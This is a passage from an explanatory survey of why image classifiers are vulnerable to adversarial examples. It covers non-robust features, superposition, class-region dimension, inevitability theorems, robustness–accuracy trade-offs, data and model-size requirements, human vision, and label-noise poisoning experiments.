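*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that networks use these patterns because they help predict the label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use anything that improves it, much as the X-ray networks used the hospital an image came from.

Their definitions are for two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A feature $f$ turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

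$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0$$

A useful but non-robust feature agrees with the label on average, but not under attack. For example, suppose the average agreement is 0.3, and an attacker can lower it by 0.5 on any image. The average under attack is then −0.2, so the feature tends to point towards the wrong class. Relying on this feature makes a network more accurate on clean images but less accurate under attack.

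The best-known evidence for such features is an experiment in which a network learns from labels that look wrong. Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. They then took each training image, say a dog, chose a target class, say "cat", and changed the pixels slightly until the network classified it as "cat". They limited the $\ell_2$ norm of the change to 0.5, so a person would still see a dog. They labeled the altered image "cat". Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and tested it on ordinary test images with the correct labels.

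In one version they chose each target class at random, and in the other they gave every class a fixed target. For example, they might label all dogs "cat". They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes.

| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
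| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The result with fixed targets is more impressive, even though the accuracy is lower, because the visible content of a picture always predicts the wrong label in that version. A network that learned from the visible dogs would call every dog in the test set a cat and score close to zero, so the 43.7% must come mostly from the tiny changes. Whatever the new network learned from them must also be present in ordinary pictures, or it would not have helped on the test set.

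Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features from the data. For each training image, they started with an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network's internal features matched those for the training image. The resulting pictures kept mostly the features that this network used. A new network trained on them without adversarial training reached good accuracy on clean images and some accuracy on adversarial ones. When they made the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the new network had almost no robustness. Changing only the data changed how robust a network became, which is hard to explain if adversarial examples are caused entirely by the network's linearity.

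### Disputes over the mislabelled images

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether visible content could have leaked into the altered images. A small change towards "cat" may add a faint trace of something a person would recognise as cat-like. With random targets, nothing else visible predicts the label, so that trace could be enough to learn from. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten features known to be robust. It scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on the random-target images, but 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-target ones. Leakage may account for a good part of the 63.3% accuracy with random targets, and a more capable classifier might have found more of it. Leakage does not seem to account for the 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets.

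*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) reports a similar result without altering any pixels. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it was about 63% accurate, and collected the 18,768 training images it still got wrong. A new network trained only on these images, with the first network's wrong answers as labels, scored 49.7% on the normal test set. Wallace's explanation is that the wrong answers leak information about the first network, so the second partly copies it.

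Ilyas's team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they think useful features are indeed copied from one network to another. For example, if a network mistakes a horse on grass for a frog, the mistake shows that it associates green with frogs, and green does help to recognise frogs. This answers the main objection well, because the copied features have to work on real test images. But a green background is easy to see, so learning from wrong labels does not by itself show that networks use invisible features. That evidence has to come from the fixed-target version.

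Some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack that pushes one network towards a wrong class while pushing ten others, trained on the same data, towards the right one. At a budget of 8/255, the attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but the same images fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with the new attack. The network trained on the altered images classified only 2.5% of the test set correctly, compared with 23.7% when PGD made the changes. It gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time because it had learned from the visible content.

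Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns to learn. Every image is all black or all white apart from a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel value. But a change of 0.01 fooled a network on almost every test image after it had trained until it memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from memorising errors.

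Ilyas's team accepted both results. They claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and that fixing other faults will not remove them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from those that don't. It uses the second group to explain why training on a "robust" dataset protects a network less than adversarial training does.

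Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned both the usefulness of non-robust features and the robustness of that dataset. They trained networks by four methods, three of which, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, need no labels. They tested how well a simple classifier could recognise CIFAR-10 images from what each network had learned. Networks trained on pictures with only robust features kept at least 79.1% of their normal accuracy under every method. Those trained on pictures with only non-robust features kept 30.7% under the worst method. The researchers concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method of training.

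This does not refute Ilyas and colleagues' explanation for networks trained with labels, since the features are useful to those networks. The group's second result is a bigger problem for the explanation. A network trained on the "robust" dataset scored only 12.37% in one test under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. Ordinary training gives about zero, so the dataset helped, but it did not come close to replacing adversarial training. Fragile features in the data can explain part of the vulnerability, and the rest may depend on how a network uses the features it learns.

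### Features that share space

Each layer of a network turns the image into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers think that networks represent each feature as a direction in this space. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but it can store more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This usually works because most features are absent from any one picture. A photograph of a truck, for example, has no fur, beaks or antlers.

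Suppose a picture contains feature $i$ with strength $a_i$, and the network stores that feature along the direction $v_i$, a vector of length 1. The layer then holds $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. To read off feature $j$, the next layer measures how far $h$ points along $v_j$:

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The sum on the right is the interference from all the other features. Each term multiplies a feature's strength by its overlap with $v_j$, which is zero if the two directions are at right angles. In ordinary pictures few features are active, so the sum stays small, and the network can learn a threshold that filters it out. An attacker can make the sum large by activating many features slightly. If 100 features each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.05, raising each one by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the cat reading. If the overlaps had random signs and the attacker ignored the signs,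 the typical shift would be 0.05. Small contributions add up as they did in the linear example, but here they come from stored features instead of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on a toy model, extending earlier work by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. The model squeezes 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct all 100:

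$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

When features are rarely active, interference between them adds little error and the model stores more of them, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features were active. They trained 30 models, with each feature active 100% of the time in the first and 10% in the last. They then changed each input by up to 10% of the average input length, in a direction chosen to increase the reconstruction error. Models that stored more features per hidden unit were generally more vulnerable. The main exception was that vulnerability dipped when models stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

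Gorton and Lewis then tested whether changing robustness changes superposition. They trained the same kind of model on an equal mix of clean and adversarial inputs. This made the models more robust and reduced the number of features per hidden unit. In one pair of models they compared in detail, the average overlap was twice as high in the non-robust one. In the toy model, then, superposition and robustness affect each other.

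Gorton and Lewis could show only the second of these effects in a real image classifier, ResNet18. Nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network or measure it directly. They instead used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild another network's activations from a small number of features. Superposition should make this harder. The autoencoders did better on ResNet18 networks with more adversarial training, which suggests that the training had reduced superposition. This result does not show that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 robust.

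The measurement is also indirect. Activations that vary mainly along a few directions are easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap. This could also explain the better reconstructions, though Gorton and Lewis could think of no reason other than a difference in overlap. They also counted active features in an ordinary ResNet18. PGD raised the average number in the last layer from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many features at once, but the one-step attack raised it only to 128.

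In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) came closer to controlling superposition in real image classifiers by making each network pass all its information about a picture through a narrow layer just before the output. If that layer has two units, the directions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 have to overlap heavily, but with ten units they don't have to overlap at all. An attack that changes the network's answer from "truck" to "car" also shifts its scores for horses and ships, and the researchers predicted these side effects from the overlaps alone. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two units and 0.16 with ten.

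So overlaps do shape attacks on real classifiers when features have little room. But attacks also succeeded against the ten-unit networks, where overlaps in the final layer explained little about them. The two-unit networks were also poor classifiers, with a clean accuracy of 58.7% compared with 89.3% for the ten-unit networks. In Stevinson and colleagues' own toy task, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded after they removed the bottleneck. They concluded that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary, and that other weaknesses may matter more in networks with plenty of room for their features.

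### What robust training removes

Gorton and Lewis did not establish why adversarial training reduces superposition. In August 2026, Adam Elimadi suggested in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training makes a network discard its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. This explanation would connect the superposition account with that of Ilyas and colleagues.

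Elimadi used the same toy model but decided in advance which features were robust, multiplying the values of 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The 70 weak features served as the non-robust ones, because a small change to the input can outweigh them. After adversarial training, the model had dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity tested, whereas a model with ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

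The match is perfect, but the experiment's set-up made that likely. A weak feature's values are 30 times smaller than a strong one's, so dropping it adds about 900 times less to the squared error. The attack's budget depended on the length of the whole input, which the strong features dominate. At 80% sparsity, the budget for a typical input is about 1.3, more than six times the largest value a weak feature can have. The model also has no labels and only reconstructs its input, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features are useful for predicting a label. Elimadi's result shows how the two accounts could fit together, but it has yet to be tested on a real classifier.

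### The region that a network calls "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues studied the full range of images that a network would call a cat. Let $p(\text{cat}\mid x)$ be the network's confidence that image $x$ shows a cat, and $D$ the number of pixel values. The region that the network confidently accepts is

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(\text{cat}\mid x)>0.9\}$$

To sample this region, they started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network's confidence passed 90%. They repeated this many times and measured in how many directions the results varied, using the participation ratio:

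$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th of $D$ perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

For RobustBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the accepted region for each class had a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Real photographs of one class had a dimension of about 10. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. (These are measures of how widely the region spreads. In the strict mathematical sense it has all 3,072 dimensions for any network whose confidence varies smoothly, because a tiny change in any direction leaves a 95% confidence above 90%.)

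Most of the sampled images classified as cats looked like noise. The pattern was similar for an ordinary ImageNet network and for CLIP, which matches images with text. The regions of images that the ImageNet network accepted as a given class had more than 130,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions. CLIP's region for a string of nonsense letters was about as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

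A region that spreads in almost every direction will pass close to almost any image. A sheet of paper hung in a room is some distance from most points in it, but a block that nearly fills the room is close to all of them. Salvatore and colleagues made this precise for a region shaped like a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with its centre at a random point. The average squared distance from a random image to the region is approximately

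$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R\Big\}^2$$

where $R$ is a kind of average radius. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no width adds $1/6$, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term covers the directions in which it does have width, and vanishes if the ellipsoid is wide enough. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional region to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

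A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, still four times as long as the change made by shifting every pixel value by 8/255. The ellipsoid therefore illustrates the trend but is too far away to produce standard adversarial examples. In real networks with the largest regions, the squared distance from random noise fell nearly to zero.

If this account is right, more robust networks should have regions with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and found a clear correlation between robustness and fewer dimensions. The regions of the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions, far more than real photographs. The regions for a few classes, such as horses and deer, had even fewer dimensions, and some samples from them began to look like the animals.

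### Does the correlation show cause?

The correlation alone doesn't show that high dimension makes networks vulnerable. The robust networks became robust through adversarial training, which could shrink the regions and improve robustness separately, or shrink the regions by making the networks more robust.

The sampling method is another problem, because it would probably produce some correlation between dimension and robust accuracy even if dimension had no effect of its own. Every search starts from random noise, which varies in nearly all 3,072 directions. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change is enough to reach 90% confidence, so the samples keep almost all the variety of the noise. With a robust network, the search has to move further, and the samples can lose much of that variety. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how easy the network is to push towards an answer,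 which is close to what robust accuracy measures.

One of the 18 networks also fits the simple version of the account poorly. Its robust accuracy was 43.21%, but the dimensions of its regions ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The frog region had almost as many dimensions as in a network with no robustness.

A better test would be to shrink the accepted regions without adversarial training and see whether robust accuracy rises. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that new training methods should aim to reduce the dimension, but their experiments used networks that others had already trained.

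### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible because they describe different parts of one process. The data may contain useful but fragile patterns, which a network stores in overlapping directions. Because the network behaves almost linearly, many small changes to these patterns add up. As a result, the network could assign a huge region of possible inputs to every class.

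Even so, the accounts disagree about where a feature's fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues think it depends on the data and on how much the attacker can change the input. Stevinson and colleagues think it depends on how the network stores the feature, so the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another. Researchers could test these views by giving a real network enough room to store every feature without overlap. Ordinary training should then make the network robust if superposition is the main cause, but leave it vulnerable if fragile features are, because it would still rely on those features. Building a larger network is not enough, since it may use the extra room to store more features.

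Other predictions don't distinguish between the accounts as well. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that smaller changes are enough to fool networks as image resolution rises. On one dataset, the mean squared change fell by a factor of about 15 between the lowest and highest resolutions. The linear account predicts something like this because more pixels can contribute, but arguments from high-dimensional geometry predict it too. The paper leaves open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks.

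Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer, in which adversarial examples made for one network also fool others, to different networks learning the same fragile features. They trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. Nakkiran's special adversarial examples fit the same pattern, since they hardly transferred and taught a new network almost nothing useful.

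In the superposition account, an attack transfers if two networks arrange their features similarly. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in their toy task by changing which input features tended to occur together. When features occurred independently, each training run arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features were linked in pairs, 33% transferred. When all the features were linked in a ring, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% transferred. Even in the 5% case, both networks had learned the same task from the same kind of data, so shared data alone does not guarantee transfer.

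Li, Wang and colleagues found something similar in real classifiers. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. This is hard to explain if the data alone determines which fragile features a network learns. The feature account and the superposition account are both consistent with it if the training method affects what a network learns or how it stores what it learns.

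The size of the accepted region explains transfer least well. If two networks each have a huge "cat" region, each network has a "cat" image close to every photograph of a dog, but it may not be the same image for both. Something else, such as shared features, would have to make the two regions overlap near the photograph.

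## Theorems on whether adversarial examples can be avoided

Attack experiments test only particular networks, so they cannot show whether a network that resists every attack is possible. A theorem can, because a proof may cover every possible classifier. But a proof needs an exact description of the data, and nobody has one for photographs. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin compare twelve theorems on the subject, most of which assume that the data are drawn from a simple probability distribution. They acknowledge a gap between these results and practice, so a theorem's relevance depends on how realistic its assumptions are.

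### Almost every point is close to an error

Several of the theorems rest on a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. On a globe, a polar cap that covers 1% of the surface extends about 11 degrees from the pole, and the average point is nearly 80 degrees from the cap's edge. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of a sphere's surface extends about 84 degrees, almost to the equator. Most of the surface also lies close to the equator, so the average point is only about 6 degrees from the cap.

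Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this to classifiers that tell apart points on two nested spheres, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. Let $E$ be the set of points on the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, $\mu(E)$ its share of the surface, and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. In $n$ dimensions, approximately,

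$$d(E)\le\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $q$. The proof uses an older theorem: of all regions with a given area, a cap is the one farthest from the average point. Errors arranged in any other shape are closer still. It remains to find the edge of the cap. Each coordinate of a random point behaves like a normal variable with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a cap with share $\mu(E)$ starts at the height given by the formula, while the average point has height zero.

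For a classifier with a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, the distance is at most about

$$\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{500}}\approx 0.10$$

Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart, so the nearest error is very close by comparison. Doubling the distance to the nearest error would require reducing the error rate by a factor of about 6,000, to below two in a million.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the networks' errors were about as far away as the theorem allows. Another network made no mistakes on 20 million test points, yet an attack restricted to the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. But a simpler network, whose design suited the problem, learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also describes a nearly perfect robust classifier for these spheres.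 The theorem shows that even a small error rate puts errors close to almost every point, but it does not rule out an error rate of zero.

### Whether photographs are spread out enough

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Let $U$ be the highest density that a class of images reaches, where 1 would mean that the class is spread evenly over all possible images. Suppose the classifier gives this class's label to no more than half of all possible images. Then a random image from the class is either already misclassified or within an $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of an error, with probability at least

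$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The images with other labels fill at least half of the space, so almost every possible image lies close to one of them. The remaining images are safe but occupy a tiny volume, and the chance that an image from the class falls inside it is at most this volume times $U$.

If $U=1$, the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 is enough to make at least 93% of images vulnerable for any classifier. But if every pixel value in one class stays within half of the brightness range, $U$ is $2^{3072}$, because each image has 3,072 values, and the formula guarantees nothing until the budget reaches about 18.

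Photographs are probably much more concentrated than that, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that real photographs of one class have a dimension of only 10 to 20. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues considered it unclear whether the theorems apply to images and, in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), proposed a way to estimate this from a dataset. For MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so geometry cannot have kept it from doing better.

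Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether high resolution makes networks vulnerable. They enlarged the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Ordinary networks became easier to fool, but the best achievable robustness, relative to the length of the image, provably stayed the same. CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable than networks for enlarged digits with about as many pixels, which suggests that the variety of the images is the cause. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance. Zhao likewise thinks that this geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

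A theorem can also make assumptions about the network instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that image networks with random parameters have adversarial examples. Training changes those parameters, so the proof does not directly cover the networks people use.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

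Even with unlimited data, clean and robust accuracy can conflict. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. One reliable feature equals $y$ with probability $p=0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

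With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature predicts the right class only 51% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move that mean to $-0.03y$, and a classifier that relies on the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack cannot change the sign of the reliable feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

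No classifier can combine the advantages of both. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta=19\,\delta$$

A clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. After an attack, the weak features point to the wrong class, while the reliable feature usually points to the right one. An input with this conflict is indistinguishable from an ordinary member of the other class whose reliable feature is wrong, as it is for 5% of ordinary inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on only 1% of ordinary inputs, so it can follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. Under attack, 95% of inputs present this conflict, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right, which is 19% of all inputs.

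The proof assumes that no robust feature predicts the label with more than 95% accuracy, and nobody knows whether photographs have a similar limit. The lower clean accuracy of today's robust models fits the theorem but could also come from imperfect training. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to weakly predictive pixels, while a robust one did not. When training data were scarce, however, adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST.

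The attacker in the example is also stronger than a change of 0.06 suggests, because changing all 10,000 features by that much moves the input an $\ell_2$ distance of 6, the full distance between the centres of the two classes' weak features. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved that, as the budget $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the robust boundary for sufficiently flexible classifiers stays within a distance of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon$ of the most accurate one, depending on how regular that boundary is. Robustness to small budgets should therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, though the result concerns the position of the boundary and doesn't give the percentage of accuracy lost at a budget like 8/255.

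When data are limited, even flexible models can face a trade-off between accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy on attacked ones. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies a range of attack sizes for which no learning method can achieve the best possible rate of improvement on both.

### How many examples robust learning needs

A robust classifier may exist but take far more data to learn. In 2018 Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showed this for two overlapping clouds of points. Each input is

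$$x=y\theta+\sigma z$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt{d}$, $z$ is standard normal noise, and $\sigma$ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. In high dimensions, each coordinate is mostly noise. Even so, one labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner uses $w=yx$ as a list of weights and labels new inputs by the sign of $w\cdot x$. The signal adds up over all $d$ coordinates to a score of about $d$, while most of the noise cancels.

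Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack the noise in the weights no longer cancels. As in the linear example from the attack experiments, the attacker can shift the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, here roughly $\varepsilon\sigma d$. This exceeds the signal once $\varepsilon$ is larger than about $1/\sigma$. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the learner needs $n$ to be about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better:

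$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\le n\le c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

With fewer examples than the lower limit, robust accuracy is barely above 50%. For a fixed budget, the extra data needed grows with $\sqrt{d}$, so typical ImageNet pictures require about seven times as much as CIFAR-10 pictures. Because the constants $c$ and $c'$ are unknown, the theorem can't be used to calculate how many pictures to collect.

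If every coordinate is instead either $+1$ or $-1$, one example is again enough, because a classifier can round each altered value back to the nearer of the two, which undoes any change smaller than 1. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and a rounding layer gave networks nearly state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST at a budget of 0.1. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

The experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest a shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues' network learned to classify its training images correctly even under attack, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with 87% of clean ones. The later gains from training on millions of generated images fit this explanation. However, real images may contain less noise than the theorem assumes, and a network with suitable built-in assumptions could need fewer examples.

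*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers a weaker goal, in which models have to withstand most perturbations within the budget instead of all of them. For some problems, this also takes no more data than ordinary learning and reduces clean accuracy very little. But an attacker searches for the perturbations that such a model may get wrong.

### How large a smooth model must be

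Roughly $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ training examples, but the resulting function may change abruptly between those examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a smooth fit requires far more parameters. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that produced it. When $L$ is small, a small perturbation of the input cannot change the output much.

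Suppose the labels contain unpredictable noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ examples of dimension $d$ with a mean squared error of at most $\sigma^2-\tau$, it must have memorised some of that noise. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order

$$\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

To keep $L$ from growing, $p$ has to be about $nd$, or $d$ times as many parameters as a fit of any kind requires.

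The proof starts with one smooth function chosen before anyone sees the data. Concentration of measure makes its output nearly constant over most inputs, so it cannot often be near $+1$ and also often near $-1$. At least one of these has a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. If the labels are random signs, the chance that the function fits all $n$ examples is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about

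$$e^{\,p-nd/L^2}$$

This is tiny unless $p$ reaches about $nd/L^2$.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so $nd$ is about 47 million. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so replacing $d$ with an effective dimension of 15 to 150 reduces the product to between 1 and 9 million. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, but their estimate is closer to these results than the old rule of one parameter per example.

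"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" counts 14 million images in ImageNet and estimates that good robust models for it need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robust networks of the time had at most about a billion. The estimate assumes an effective dimension in the thousands, but the paper also cites a measurement of about 40, which would give only 560 million parameters. The prediction therefore depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which nobody can measure well.

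*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) extends the law to classifiers, whose outputs jump from one label to another and so have no useful Lipschitz constant. It uses the average distance to the decision boundary instead, and again proves that a stable fit needs about $nd$ parameters. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on parameter size for a common family of two-layer networks, though its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke had already shown that the law can fail without such a limit once a network has three layers.

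The assumption about concentration is harder to remove. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, proved the same bound for data with more extreme values, but only if the model is not too large compared with the number of examples. For larger models the guaranteed bound is weaker, and Peter constructed data for which the original bound does fail. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption and obtains a bound of order $n^{1/d}$. For a million images with 3,072 values each, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.005, which restricts the model hardly at all. *Does Order Matter* (2026), by More, Das and colleagues, connects this general bound to errors on attacked test data, a link that Bubeck and Sellke had left open.

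Under the law, size is also only a necessary condition for robustness. Peter cites work on simple networks with fixed random features that remain non-robust at any size. The law does not apply to a model that stops training before it memorises noise, as Nakkiran's network did when training ended after one pass through the data.

### Human vision as a counterexample

People recognise objects in photographs without being misled by pixel changes of 8/255. If brains can do this, then an accurate and robust classifier exists, and any theorem that rules one out must assume something untrue of photographs. This is a good reply to geometric arguments that adversarial examples are inevitable, but it is weaker against results on how much data and how large a model robustness requires, since those don't claim that robustness is impossible. A brain has had years of visual experience and has far more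 connections than any network in these experiments.

Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because machines use fragile features that people ignore. The CIFAR-10 estimates fit this explanation, since people label unaltered pictures less accurately than the best ordinary network. Human vision therefore does not prove that a classifier could be robust without losing the last few points of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

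People are not completely immune either. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed pictures to volunteers for less than a tenth of a second. The volunteers chose the wrong answer more often when the pictures had been altered to fool neural networks. This weakens the counterexample for quick glances, but people normally have time to look again.

A fair comparison would also need an attack designed for the person being tested. Attackers can compute the slopes of a network's loss, but nobody can do this for a brain, so tests on people have to use images made to fool machines. Images made to fool other networks did far less harm to Mądry and colleagues' robust network than a direct attack did, and nobody knows how large that difference would be for a person.

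## Poisoning experiments that try to lower overall accuracy

Most of the bad training data in experiments on overall accuracy has been either random or produced by attacks that researchers have since improved on, so it is uncertain how well deep networks would tolerate bad data from a capable attacker.

### A hundred random labels for each correct one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept every correctly labelled training image and added copies with random labels. With 100 random labels for each correct one, a small image network still classified 91% of MNIST test digits correctly. A 101-layer network scored 85% on CIFAR-10 with 10 random labels for each correct one. On ImageNet, with five random labels for each correct one, a network's top five predictions included the right class 70% of the time.

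This is possible because the correct label is still the most common one. A hundred random labels for a picture of a 3 include about ten 3s and about ten of every other digit, and the correct label raises the count for 3 to about eleven. A network minimises its average loss by giving each label a probability equal to its share, which is 10.9% for 3 and 9.9% for each of the others. Accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability, so a lead of one percentage point is enough. During training, the random labels push the parameters in conflicting directions, so their effects mostly cancel, while the correct labels all push the same way.

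The network needs enough correct labels to detect such a small lead. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Irrelevant images did less harm than mislabelled ones. On CIFAR-10, randomly labelled pictures from a related dataset lowered accuracy about half as much as mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, and images of pure static did not lower it at all.

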